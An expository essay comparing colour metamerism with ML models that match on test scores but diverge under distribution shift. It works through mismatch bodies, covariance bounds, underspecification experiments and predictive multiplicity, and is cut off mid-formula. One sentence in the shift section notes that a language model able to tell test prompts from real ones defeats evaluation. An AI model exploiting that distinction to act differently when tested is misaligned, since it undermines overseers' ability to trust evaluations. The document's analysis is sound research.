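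How often matches fail depends on which surfaces are in a scene, but the limits on how much matching surfaces could differ under a new light can also be studied. In *Metamer Mismatching*, Logvinenko, Funt and Godau worked out how to calculate the set of all colours that surfaces matching under one light can take under another. Colour scientists call this set the metamer mismatch body or metamer mismatch volume.

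The single-receptor eye from the first section is the simplest case. Under a lamp that emits 100 units each of short-wave and long-wave light, every fabric whose two reflectances add up to 100% sends back 100 units, so these fabrics all match. Under the lamp with 50 units of short-wave and 150 of long-wave light, a fabric that reflects all the short-wave light and none of the long-wave light sends back 50 units, and one that does the reverse sends back 150. The mismatch body is therefore the interval from 50 to 150. The two fabrics in the original example, at 90 and 110, span only a fifth of that interval.

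The body of possible colours under the new light has no gaps, because the average of two matching reflectances also matches, and its colour under the new light lies halfway between theirs. The body's size depends on the starting colour and is largest for a mid-grey. Only a perfect black reflects no light and only a perfect white reflects all of it, so each has a single possible reflectance and no mismatch can occur.

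For the human eye, the body is a three-dimensional solid with axes X, Y and Z. The surfaces on its boundary are again extreme, reflecting all or none of the light at each wavelength. Logvinenko and colleagues approximated the boundary with reflectances that jump between 0% and 100% at five wavelengths. In their most striking example, 20 such surfaces all match a flat grey under a green light but spread into a full circle of hues under a neutral one.

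Logvinenko, Funt and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking Colour Constancy*, concluded from calculations of this kind that mismatching is too large to ignore. They argue that if one colour can turn into so many, a surface has no true colour for the eye to recover under every light, and researchers should give up the idea of colour constancy. The strength of their argument depends partly on whether surfaces like those on the boundary exist. Unlike paints and leaves, those surfaces switch from reflecting no light to reflecting all of it within a nanometre.

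Zhang, Funt and Mirzaei (2016), in *Metamer mismatching in practice versus theory*, replaced the imaginary surfaces with measured ones. They assembled about 25 million distinct reflectances of skin, food, textiles, plants, paintings and other things. They took the colours of 1,600 standard paint chips under each of ten lights. For each colour, they found all the measured reflectances that nearly matched it and calculated the colours of those reflectances under D65. The measured mismatch body is the smallest convex solid containing these calculated colours. The average volumes for some of the lights, in cubic XYZ units, were as follows.

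| Light under which the surfaces match | Theoretical volume | Measured volume |
|---|---|---|
| D50, a slightly yellower daylight | 5 | 5 |
| D200, a very blue daylight | 24 | 4 |
| Illuminant A | 140 | 18 |
| LED from a mobile phone | 1,459 | 22 |
| F4, a fluorescent lamp | 6,522 | 105 |
| FL11 | 9,121 | 68 |

Illuminant A, the LED and F4 have almost the same colour, but their theoretical volumes differ by a factor of more than 40 and their measured volumes by a factor of about 6. So a lamp's colour is a poor guide to how severely it will test a match. Lamps with sharp peaks have the largest theoretical volumes, presumably because a surface with abrupt jumps in reflectance can reflect one peak completely and absorb the next. Real reflectances are smoother and cannot change as much from one peak to the next. For FL11, the measured volume is less than 1% of the theoretical one.

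Comparing volumes exaggerates the gap between the measured and theoretical bodies, because volume grows with the cube of the width. Zhang and colleagues took cube roots to get a rough diameter for each body, fitted a straight line to the diameters for the ten lights, and used its slope to estimate that the measured diameter was 15% of the theoretical one. The actual ratio of the two diameters differs from this slope and varies between lights. Cube roots of the average volumes give a ratio of about 20% for FL11, 50% for illuminant A and 100% for D50.

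The daylight figures may not be informative about real surfaces. Zhang and colleagues accepted any reflectance within one XYZ unit of the starting colour, and a ball with a radius of one unit already has a volume of about 4, so measured volumes of 4 or 5 could come mostly from this tolerance. Other features of the method make the measured bodies too small. Adding surfaces to the collection can only enlarge a body, and measuring in steps of 10 nanometres smooths away fine detail in the reflectances. Zhang and colleagues therefore regard the measured bodies as a lower limit and the theoretical ones as an upper limit.

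Evidence from people also suggests that the theoretical mismatch bodies overstate the problem in everyday life. Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj (2024), in *Color constancy in real-world settings*, asked people in an office to pick, from memory, the paint chip that matched a familiar object of their own, under ordinary daylight and under daylight through four coloured filters. Under the filters, people chose the same chip as in ordinary daylight half the time, and that chip or one of its neighbours 90% of the time. Objects with larger mismatch bodies did not produce significantly worse results, although with only 17 objects the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Among 11,302 measured reflectances, the chosen colours had about six metamers each on average, and eight of the 17 had none.

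Knowing which surfaces exist also improves predictions. Zhang and colleagues predicted a surface's colour under D65 from its colour under another light, without knowing its reflectance. They used the centre of the measured mismatch body as the guess and tested it on 5,069 other reflectances. The average error was smallest, at 0.31 CIEDE2000 units, when the first light was D50, and largest, at 1.66, when it was F4. CAT02, a standard formula that adjusts colours for a change of light without using information about surfaces, had average errors of 0.50 and 3.69 for the same two lights. Errors tended to be larger when the measured body was larger, because a single guess had to cover a wider range of possible colours.

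## What corresponds to the light, the surface and the eye when the objects are models?

A fabric's tristimulus value is a sum over wavelengths, and a model's test score is a sum over inputs. For a model f, the average loss under an evaluation distribution P is

L_P(f) = Σ p(x) ℓ_f(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of drawing input x, and the loss ℓ_f(x) measures how bad f's output on x is. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. The sum has the same form as the one for X, with inputs in place of wavelengths, which suggests the following correspondence.

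| Colour | Models |
|---|---|
| Light: power at each wavelength | Evaluation distribution: probability of each input |
| Surface: reflectance at each wavelength | Behaviour: the output on every possible input |
| Eye: the observer's sensitivity curves | Metric: the rule that turns outputs into a score |
| Pigments in the surface | Internals |

A model's behaviour includes its outputs on inputs that are not in the test, just as a fabric has a reflectance at wavelengths that a given lamp does not emit. The analogy is weaker between the eye and the metric, because an observer's curves only multiply the reflectance, whereas a metric can compare an output with the right answer in any way its designer chooses. The arithmetic of weighted sums applies only after the metric has turned each output into a loss.

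Metamers look like a case-by-case match to an observer, but mathematically they are closer to an aggregate match. Two models with the same average score may each do better on some inputs and worse on others, and these differences cancel under P just as a metameric black cancels under the reference illuminant. Models that match exactly case by case are more like two white shirts that differ only in their response to ultraviolet, seen under a lamp that emits none. The test contains no inputs on which the models differ, so there are no differences to cancel.

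### Different pigments, same spectrum

Dyes affect a colour match only through the reflectance they produce. Two fabrics with different dyes but exactly the same reflectance curve would match under every lamp and for every observer. They would not be metamers, because metameric fabrics have different reflectance curves.

Neural networks provide many such pairs. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) calls two networks functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in that set. The two networks may have different architectures, or the same architecture with different weights.

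The simplest example is a change of order. A small network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁, applies a function σ to each of the resulting numbers separately, and multiplies the results by a second matrix W₂. The numbers in the middle are the activations of its hidden units. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) considers what happens when a permutation matrix Π shuffles the hidden units and both weight matrices change to suit:

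(W₂Πᵀ) σ(ΠW₁x) = W₂ΠᵀΠ σ(W₁x) = W₂ σ(W₁x)

The first step works because σ acts on each number separately, so shuffling the numbers before or after it makes no difference. The second works because Πᵀ undoes Π. The weights have changed, but the output is the same for every x. If σ is the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged.

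Networks that compute the same function can differ by more than shuffling and rescaling. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer. For each network, they measured how similar the hidden activations were for every pair of inputs, a common way to compare internals. Two networks that computed exactly the same function could have nearly uncorrelated similarity patterns if they had more hidden units than they needed. Networks that computed different functions could have highly correlated patterns. So neither a difference nor a resemblance in internals is enough to tell whether two models will split. Theiss and colleagues also found that the function does determine the pattern under some conditions, for instance when a rule selects the network with the smallest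 weights.

In one small example, they trained networks with two hidden units on XOR, a task with four possible inputs in which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. Training produced six solutions, which fell into two families. Both families solve the task but compute different functions, so they must differ on inputs other than the four that define it.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the full picture records its output for every input. Since the pictures match, no choice of pixels could distinguish the networks. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolution, and the other from ordinary training to reproduce the image. Images of what each hidden unit computes show that the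 evolved network builds the skull from fairly separate, reusable parts, while the trained one splits and tangles the same information.

Changing the networks themselves can reveal the difference. When Kumar and colleagues varied individual weights, the evolved network was much better at varying the underlying concepts of its picture. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) measures this kind of difference for a simpler task, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. It compares two systems that give the same answers with the same confidence. One stores a separate list of scores for each pair of numbers, and the other applies one shared rule to all pairs.

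Lžičař counts the independent ways small changes to each system can alter its predictions. There are p² pairs, and each has p − 1 independent scores, because adding the same amount to all p scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. The lookup table therefore has p²(p − 1) independent changes and the shared rule only p − 1. The counts are 100 and 4 for p = 5, and 1,210 and 10 for p = 11.

Networks trained on the task had the predicted counts. But networks with random weights had the same counts for p = 5 and p = 7, so the count cannot show that training produced a shared rule. The count also depends on which changes the investigator allows, which the predictions do not determine.

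Two fabrics with identical spectra but different dyes might fade differently in the sun. Similarly, two models that behave identically might diverge when retrained or compressed, so someone who plans to do either has reason to care about a model's internals even if its behaviour is fully known. When models diverge because of new inputs, their internals matter only if they help to predict behaviour on untested inputs.

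### The size of a split

Suppose f and g have the same average loss under P, and let d(x) = ℓ_g(x) − ℓ_f(x), which is positive where g does worse. Because the averages are equal,

Σ p(x) d(x) = 0

Now let the inputs come from a new distribution Q. Assume that P covers Q, meaning that every input that can occur under Q can also occur under P. The split is the average of d under Q. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) turns it into an average under P:

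Σ q(x) d(x) = Σ p(x) w(x) d(x), where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

The ratio w is above 1 for inputs that become more common and below 1 for those that become rarer. Its average under P is 1, because the probabilities q(x) add up to 1. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and here the average of d is zero. So

split = Cov_P(w, d)

The split is large when the inputs on which g does worse become more common. It is zero if the shift is uncorrelated with the models' differences, however large those differences are.

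A covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The variance of w under P has a name of its own, the χ² divergence of Q from P:

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ p(x) (w(x) − 1)²

This gives the bound

|split| ≤ √χ²(Q‖P) × SD_P(d)

*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version, which limits how much the average of any quantity can differ between two populations. The populations in the paper are patients who did and did not receive a treatment, but the proof doesn't depend on this. *Generalization Bounds for Causal Regression* (2024) derives the same limit by a different method.

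Written with the correlation between w and d, the formula is exact:

split = correlation × √χ² × SD_P(d)

Estimating SD_P(d) requires both models' results on each test question. Estimating χ² requires a sample of the new inputs but not their correct answers. Estimating the correlation requires both the test results and the sample. The correlation also shows which model does better on the new inputs, whereas a metamerism index does not give the direction of a colour difference.

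### A worked example

Suppose 90% of test inputs are of type A and 10% are of type B. Model f makes errors on 10% of each type, while model g makes errors on 5% of type A and 55% of type B.

| | Type A | Type B | Test mix, 90/10 | New mix, 50/50 | New mix, 95/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of f | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Error rate of g | 5% | 55% | 10% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Difference, in points | −5 | +45 | 0 | +20 | −2.5 |

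Models f and g tie in the test. If the two types become equally common, g makes three times as many errors as f, but if type A becomes slightly more common than it was in the test, g is the better model.

For the 50/50 mix, w is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for type A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for type B. The covariance is

0.9 × 0.556 × (−5) + 0.1 × 5 × 45 = −2.5 + 22.5 = 20 points

χ² is 0.9 × (0.556 − 1)² + 0.1 × (5 − 1)² = 1.78, and its square root is 1.33. The variance of d is 0.9 × 5² + 0.1 × 45² = 225, so its standard deviation is 15 points. The bound is 1.33 × 15 = 20 points, the same as the split. The two are equal because d and w each take only two values, one per type, so their correlation is exactly 1 or −1. For the 95/5 mix, √χ² is 1/6 and the bound is 2.5 points, again equal to the size of the split.

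This calculation can use the average difference within each type because the shift changes only the proportions of the types, so w is the same for every input of a given type. Someone who didn't know the types would have to use the differences on single questions, where d is −100, 0 or 100 points. If the two models' errors are independent within each type, the standard deviation of d is about 42 points and the bound is about 57. The split is still 20, so knowing the types makes the bound almost three times tighter.

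The type averages also limit how far a change in the mix of types can separate the two models' scores. g would score 5 points higher than f if every input were of type A, and 45 points lower if every input were of type B. This range corresponds to the metamer mismatch body, the set of colours that a match can turn into under a new light. But a shift could also favour particular questions within a type. If it left only questions that f gets right and g gets wrong, the gap would be 100 points. Any two models that differ in this way on even a few test questions would score differently under some shift, just as any two surfaces whose spectra differ in the visible range would look different under some lamp. Forecasting a gap therefore requires specifying which shifts are likely.

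Real models rarely have exactly equal scores. If g starts with a small gap, the gap under Q is

(gap under P) + Cov_P(w, d)

Suppose g makes errors on 5.5% of type A and 55.5% of type B, so its error rate in the test is half a point higher than f's. The covariance is still 20 points, so the gap at 50/50 is 20.5 points. Subtracting the original half point isolates the effect of the shift exactly, unlike the additive correction for colours, because a constant difference in loss has the same average under every distribution.

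The gap under P is an estimate. With 1,000 test questions and the standard deviation of 42 points found above, its standard error is about 1.3 points, so two models that tie on the test could truly differ by two points in either direction.

If two models match exactly case by case, d is zero on every input that can occur in the test, so its standard deviation is zero and no shift that P covers can split them. A nearly exact match only limits the size of the split. Suppose that on one input in 1,000 exactly one of the models is wrong, and that each model accounts for half of these errors. The standard deviation of d is then 3.2 points, and a shift with the same χ² as the 50/50 mix could split the models by at most 4.2 points.

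### When the differences themselves change

The formula assumes that d(x) stays the same while the inputs' probabilities change, which fails if the right answers change. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts whether people have a job from demographic data. Trained on data from West Virginia, it was 70% accurate there but only 61% accurate in Maryland. Part of such a drop can occur because people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of having a job in the two states. The model's outputs for those people are the same in both states but its losses differ, which corresponds in the table to the same surface seen by a different observer.

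Cai and colleagues divide a drop in performance into three parts, caused by familiar but difficult inputs becoming more common, changes in the right answers, and inputs that were rare or absent in training. To separate them, they train a classifier to predict whether an input came from the original or the new population, and treat the inputs it can't reliably assign to either as common to both. They developed the method for a single model, but one could apply it to two models and subtract the results. Only the part due to familiar inputs becoming more or less common would then follow from the models' results on the original test.

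The assumption also fails for a model that keeps learning from its inputs after deployment. Its behaviour depends on the distribution of those inputs, much as a fluorescent fabric's apparent reflectance depends on the lamp.

### Inputs that the test never contains

If an input can occur under Q but not under P, then p(x) is zero, the ratio q(x)/p(x) is undefined and the bound no longer applies. Suppose 20% of new inputs belong to a type C that the test lacked. Because the test results give no information about type C, the models' error rates on it could differ by anything from −100 to 100 points, which could shift the split by up to 20 points in either direction.

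The network that learned the positions of stars and moons is one such case, because its test pictures never had a star at the top left. A language model that can distinguish test prompts from real ones is an extreme case, because every real prompt differs from every test prompt in a way the model can use.

Even when P formally covers Q, the bound may be too loose to help. If inputs have 100 independent features and each shifts only slightly, with a χ² of 0.1, the total χ² is 1.1¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 13,800, because the values of 1 + χ² multiply for independent features. The square root of that total is about 117. With the 15-point standard deviation from the worked example, the bound on the split would be about 1,760 points, but error rates can't differ by more than 100 points.

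In a 2017 paper, D'Amour and colleagues ask how much two populations can differ if nobody's recorded features reveal which population they belong to. Suppose the populations are equally large and the features never make membership of either one more than 90% certain. Then χ² can't exceed about 7.1. With 10,000 independent features, the average difference in a feature's mean would have to be less than 3% of a standard deviation. Populations that differ by much more than that across so many features must contain some inputs that are almost certain to come from only one of them.

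The calculation is easier if the models' differences depend on only a few features, because shifts in the other features then don't matter. In the worked example, knowing an input's type was enough. For real models, someone has to find out which features are relevant, whereas colour scientists already know that the relevant feature is wavelength.

### Two agents that agree until conditions change

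The formula treats a model as a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. Some AI systems instead choose actions by predicting their effects. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer can forecast such a system's choices from its past behaviour. They assume that the system has a world model, a set of cause-and-effect rules, and takes the action that this model predicts will have the best result on average. They also assume that the system's predictions are correct in its training environment.

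In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients belong to five equally common types that nobody can observe. A blood-pressure variable Z is 1 for two of the types and 0 for the other three. Later, all patients also take a second drug that sets Z to 1. The table shows whether each type has a good outcome, with treatment 0 first and treatment 1 second.

| Hidden type | Usual Z | Usual outcome | Z set to 1, first world model | Z set to 1, second world model |
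|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share with a good outcome | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both world models fit the usual outcomes exactly, so an AI with either would choose treatment 1. Once everyone takes the second drug, an AI with the first model would still choose treatment 1, but one with the second model would switch to treatment 0.

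The original data did not cover this change, although an observer could easily think it did. Before the change, 40% of patients had Z = 1, but none of them belonged to types 2, 3 or 5, the only types the world models disagree about. The data therefore has to cover everything that affects the outcome, including what nobody recorded.

The data still allow a partial forecast. With treatment 1, all the patients who already had Z = 1 did well, and they are 40% of the total. The observer doesn't know how the other 60% would do with Z set to 1, so the overall success rate could be between 40% and 100%. With treatment 0, half of the patients with Z = 1 did well, so the rate could be between 20% and 80%. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

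If Z = 1 had been more common in the original data, the ranges would have been narrower. Suppose the success rates among patients with Z = 1 stayed the same but those patients made up a share s of the total. Treatment 1 would then succeed at least s of the time and treatment 0 at most 1 − s/2 of the time. When s is above two-thirds, the minimum for treatment 1 is higher than the maximum for treatment 0, so the observer can be sure that the AI will not choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind. They also show that data from several environments can narrow the ranges. But if the observer knows only that something about Z will change, they can't rule out any choice from past behaviour.

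These results allow for every world model that fits the data, however contrived. They therefore resemble the theoretical mismatch bodies of colour science, which are much larger than the measured ones for most lamps. Trained agents may also vary much less than the theory permits, but Bellot and colleagues used constructed examples and did not measure this.

### A change of observer

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used neural networks in place of the eye. They recorded the activations a photograph produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same activations there. Later stages receive only the output of that stage, so their activations also closely matched, and the network put both images in the same category. The two images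 are metamers for that network, and showing them to a person or another network corresponds to changing the observer.

People sorted the images into 16 categories. Metamers from the early stages of a network looked much like the original photographs, but people's accuracy fell to near chance on metamers from the last stages of all ten standard vision networks. Many of these looked like noise. The same happened with two networks trained to recognise spoken words.

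Other networks did little better than people and generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Metamers that were hard for people also tended to be hard for other networks, so Feather and colleagues concluded that each network ignores some differences that other networks do not. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs, made the metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as ordinary photographs. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that metamers built to match in several networks at once were also easier to recognise, as one would expect if the difficulty came from the peculiarities of individual networks.

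Networks that all do well on ordinary photographs can disagree about one network's metamers, which that network classifies easily and the others cannot recognise. Such images rarely occur by chance, and a network's metamers were a poor predictor of its performance under more ordinary shifts. Feather and colleagues compared 26 vision networks on two sets of altered or unusual images, such as line drawings and silhouettes. Networks whose metamers people could recognise were no more robust on either set, with correlations of −0.16 and −0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance.

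When the objects are models, changing the observer means changing the metric. The two simulated AI annotators that read notes about a drug had nearly the same accuracy, but their labels gave different estimates of the drug's effect. Both comparisons used the same inputs and outputs, so only the metric changed.

### What models lack

*MAME* (2025) cites the discovery of the eye's three types of sensor as a classic example of what metamers can reveal about an observer. Colour scientists have a standard observer, from which people with normal colour vision differ only slightly. People who evaluate models have no equivalent. They can choose accuracy, the cost of errors or any other metric, and two models that match on one may differ on another. The peculiarities that Feather and colleagues found also suggest that no typical network could serve as a standard for the rest.

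There are no standard lights for models either. A colour match that holds under the three basic spectra of daylight holds under any mixture of them. Similarly, if future inputs were always a mixture of a few known populations, two models with equal average losses on each population would have equal average losses on any mixture. Models f and g in the worked example would fail this check. But nobody has shown that the inputs a general-purpose model receives are mixtures of this kind, and users can always send it something new.

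The largest gap in the comparison is that models have no equivalent of a full spectrum that an evaluator could measure. A few dozen measurements describe a fabric well because most reflectance curves are smooth. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the words and word fragments it reads, has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens each. Kumar and colleagues could display everything their skull networks do in one image, but they call the same task intractable for a language model. An evaluator also can't safely infer how a model will respond to an untested input from its responses to similar ones because, as Feather and colleagues note, changing an image too slightly for a person to see can drastically alter a network's decision.

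## Do models with equal test scores come apart under shift?

Researchers can't list everything a large model would do, but with enough computing power they can train the same model many times, confirm that the copies get nearly the same test score, and run them all on changed inputs. Copies that match on the ordinary test often behave differently on the changed inputs, though some changes make little difference between them.

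### How to look for a split

A training procedure returns one model from a large family, such as all the functions that a network of a given design can compute. D'Amour and colleagues use F* for the set of models f that the procedure could return with an average loss L_P(f) close to the lowest possible. The ordinary test cannot distinguish the members of F*, so if they behave differently on other inputs, which behaviour the user gets is a matter of luck.

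F* is too large to list, so D'Amour and colleagues sample from it. They retrain a model after changing something that should leave its ordinary score alone. Usually this is the random seed, which can set the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They check that the copies' ordinary scores are nearly equal and then compare the copies on stress tests, of which they use three kinds:

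- A stratified test divides the ordinary test set by some feature, such as a patient's skin type, and scores each group separately.
- A shifted test uses inputs from a different distribution, such as photographs from a new type of camera.
- A contrastive test alters an input in a controlled way, for instance by replacing "a man" with "a woman", and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

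A stratified test needs no new data, and it would have shown the difference between models f and g in the previous section's worked example. A tester can run a contrastive test without knowing the right answers, because they only need to know how the answers to the two versions should be related.

A wide spread in stress-test scores does not by itself show that matched models diverge when conditions change. If the models with slightly better ordinary scores also do better under stress, they may not have been well matched. D'Amour and colleagues therefore check whether the ordinary score predicts the stress score, and whether the models differ systematically or only through scattered errors.

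### Image classifiers

Their largest set of image classifiers is 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differ only in the seed. All were trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They also fine-tuned a larger model, BiT, 30 times from a single pre-trained version, varying the seed and how they set the new starting weights. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as blur to the ordinary test images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

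| Images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 75.9% (0.11) | 86.2% (0.09) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen copies of ResNet-50 typically differ by about 0.1 points on the ordinary test, 0.3 on images with altered brightness and 2.7 on pixelated images. The ordinary score did not reliably predict which copies would do better on any of the corruptions. It had some predictive value for BiT on ObjectNet, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

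The copies' average scores remained nearly equal on ObjectNet, but the copies disagreed much more often about individual pictures. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to 51% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures from the same categories. For BiT, the figures were 25% and 9%. Many of these disagreements don't affect the score, because two copies can both be wrong in different ways.

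### Failing together and coming apart

Pixelation lowers the average accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies by 56 points. The differences between copies are small by comparison, so most of the drop is common to all of them.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such shared failures from divergence because the two can have different causes. In what they call a structural failure, a model must rely on a shortcut to get the best score on the ordinary test, as with the skin-lesion classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks. When copies diverge, some have learned a better rule and still score as well on that test. However, a shared failure does not prove a structural cause. All the copies may have learned the same shortcut because it was the easiest to learn, even though another rule would have scored just as well.

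The remedy for a failure under shift depends partly on its cause. Preventing a model from using a pattern that the best score depends on makes its ordinary score worse, but steering training towards one member of F* does not necessarily do so. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the inputs of a model that predicts kidney injury. That model had an ordinary score of 0.368, while models that had this information scored between 0.346 and 0.366.

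### Medical models

Medical test sets are often small, and a small test set can make copies of a model look more different than they are. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) measured this effect with BERT, Google's 2018 language model. Researchers fine-tuned BERT-base 1,000 times on one task, and the copies' test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points. The researchers estimated that this would fall to 0.21 points with an unlimited supply of test questions. For BERT-large, the figure fell only from 2.24 to 2.08, so most of the variation came from real differences between the copies.

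D'Amour and colleagues found this problem in a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten copies and tested them on images from a type of camera not used in training. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera (287 images) than in the ordinary test (3,712 images), and a statistical test that allowed for the different sample sizes gave a p-value of 0.007. For two of the copies, the relation between predicted risk and the actual rate of disease was nearly the same on the familiar cameras but differed on the new one. A clinic that referred every patient above a given risk could therefore refer different patients depending on which copy it had installed.

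Their evidence from skin conditions is weaker. Ten copies of a classifier varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, but chance could easily explain this for three of the four types they tested. The p-value for the fourth was 0.03. Four independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

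The kidney model uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will develop an acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Staff usually measure creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in routine morning blood samples, so a sample taken at another time can be a sign that they are worried about the patient. Of the samples taken between midnight and 6 a.m., 6.2% coincided with a kidney injury, compared with 9.2% of those taken after 6 p.m. A model can use this timing to predict injury, but that may not work in a hospital with a different routine.

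The researchers trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three network designs. They then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. In records from midnight to 6 a.m., the gap between the best and worst models grew from 1.21 to 1.96 points on a 100-point scale. The growth ranged from 44% to 62%, depending on the quarter of the day. This is a modest change, and much of the gap was between network designs rather than between seeds.

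Individual decisions changed much more. When the researchers moved early-morning records to the evening and removed the extra tests, one model withdrew 1,700 warnings and another, differing only in its seed, withdrew 1,663. Only 646 withdrawals were common to both. Some of the difference may predate the shift, because the two models may not have warned about the same patients to begin with.

### Stand-ins that stop working

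Like neural networks, linear models with similar test scores can perform differently when conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from age, sex, body mass index and genes. They sorted 4,054 relevant genetic variants into 129 clusters of variants that tend to occur together, and each model used one variant from each cluster. The choice of variants made little difference for British people, the group used to train the models, but far more for 14,898 people whom the researchers classed as non-British by ancestry. A model's rank in the British group was also a poor guide to its rank in the other group, with a correlation of 0.135.

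A model can use any variant in a cluster in place of the others as long as they occur together, just as it could use position in place of shape in the pictures of stars and moons. In another population the variants may occur together less often, and the model's accuracy can then depend on which one it uses.

D'Amour and colleagues also mathematically studied a simplified neural network that has random weights in its first layer and learns only those in its second. As the network and its training set grow, two networks with different random weights reach the same error on unshifted inputs, yet they compute functions nearly as different as that error allows. For each network, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples its error but hardly changes the other's. This shift is designed around a known target, like the lamp for finding leaves in blueberry jam, so the result doesn't show how often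 ordinary shifts will make two models' errors differ.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The widest spread in scores came from simple sentences. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with identical weights except in the final classifier and saw the same training examples in different orders. Their accuracy on the standard test ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. Pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of the answers on average, so they also came fairly close to matching case by case.

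McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, which is designed to detect whether models rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that one sentence implies another whenever the first contains all the words in the second. A model using this shortcut would wrongly conclude that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows the copies' accuracy on five kinds of sentence for which the shortcut fails, where guessing would give 50%.

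| What makes the shortcut fail | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive verb | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A copy that scores 0% is applying the shortcut, or something like it, every time rather than guessing. Almost every copy gets passive sentences wrong, so a test using only those would show a shared failure but not the split between copies. The copies were also reasonably consistent in the other five main categories of HANS. They got at least 93% right in the three categories where shortcuts give the correct answer, and did badly in the other two.

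All 100 copies scored within 1.2 points of each other on the standard test, so it probably contains few sentences with a swapped subject and object. If 5% of the test were such sentences, the copies that handle them best and worst would differ by more than 3 points in overall score, unless their results on other sentences offset the gap.

The copies may have learned different strategies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found the successful and unsuccessful copies are in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

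D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment by pre-training BERT-large five times and fine-tuning each version 20 times. All 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. Their HANS scores depended on both the pre-training seed and the fine-tuning seed. Standard scores barely predicted HANS scores (rank correlation 0.07), but were somewhat better at predicting performance on text with spelling mistakes (about 0.4). Scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly related, so knowing which model does best on one is little help in finding the best on another.

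They also ran contrastive tests for gender stereotypes, again with 100 fine-tuned copies. For each occupation, they measured whether a copy rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as closer in meaning to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. Across the copies, the correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while ordinary scores, which measured agreement with human judgements of similarity, ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90.

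### How much disagreement equal accuracy allows

Retraining finds some members of F*, but others could disagree more. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, calculated the largest possible disagreement for simple yes-or-no classifiers. They say a problem has "predictive multiplicity" when competing models of nearly equal accuracy make conflicting predictions.

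Let h₀ be the classifier with the fewest errors on the training data, and let S contain every classifier of the same type whose error rate is at most ε higher. For n people with recorded features x₁ to xₙ,

ambiguity = (1/n) Σ max_{h in S} 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

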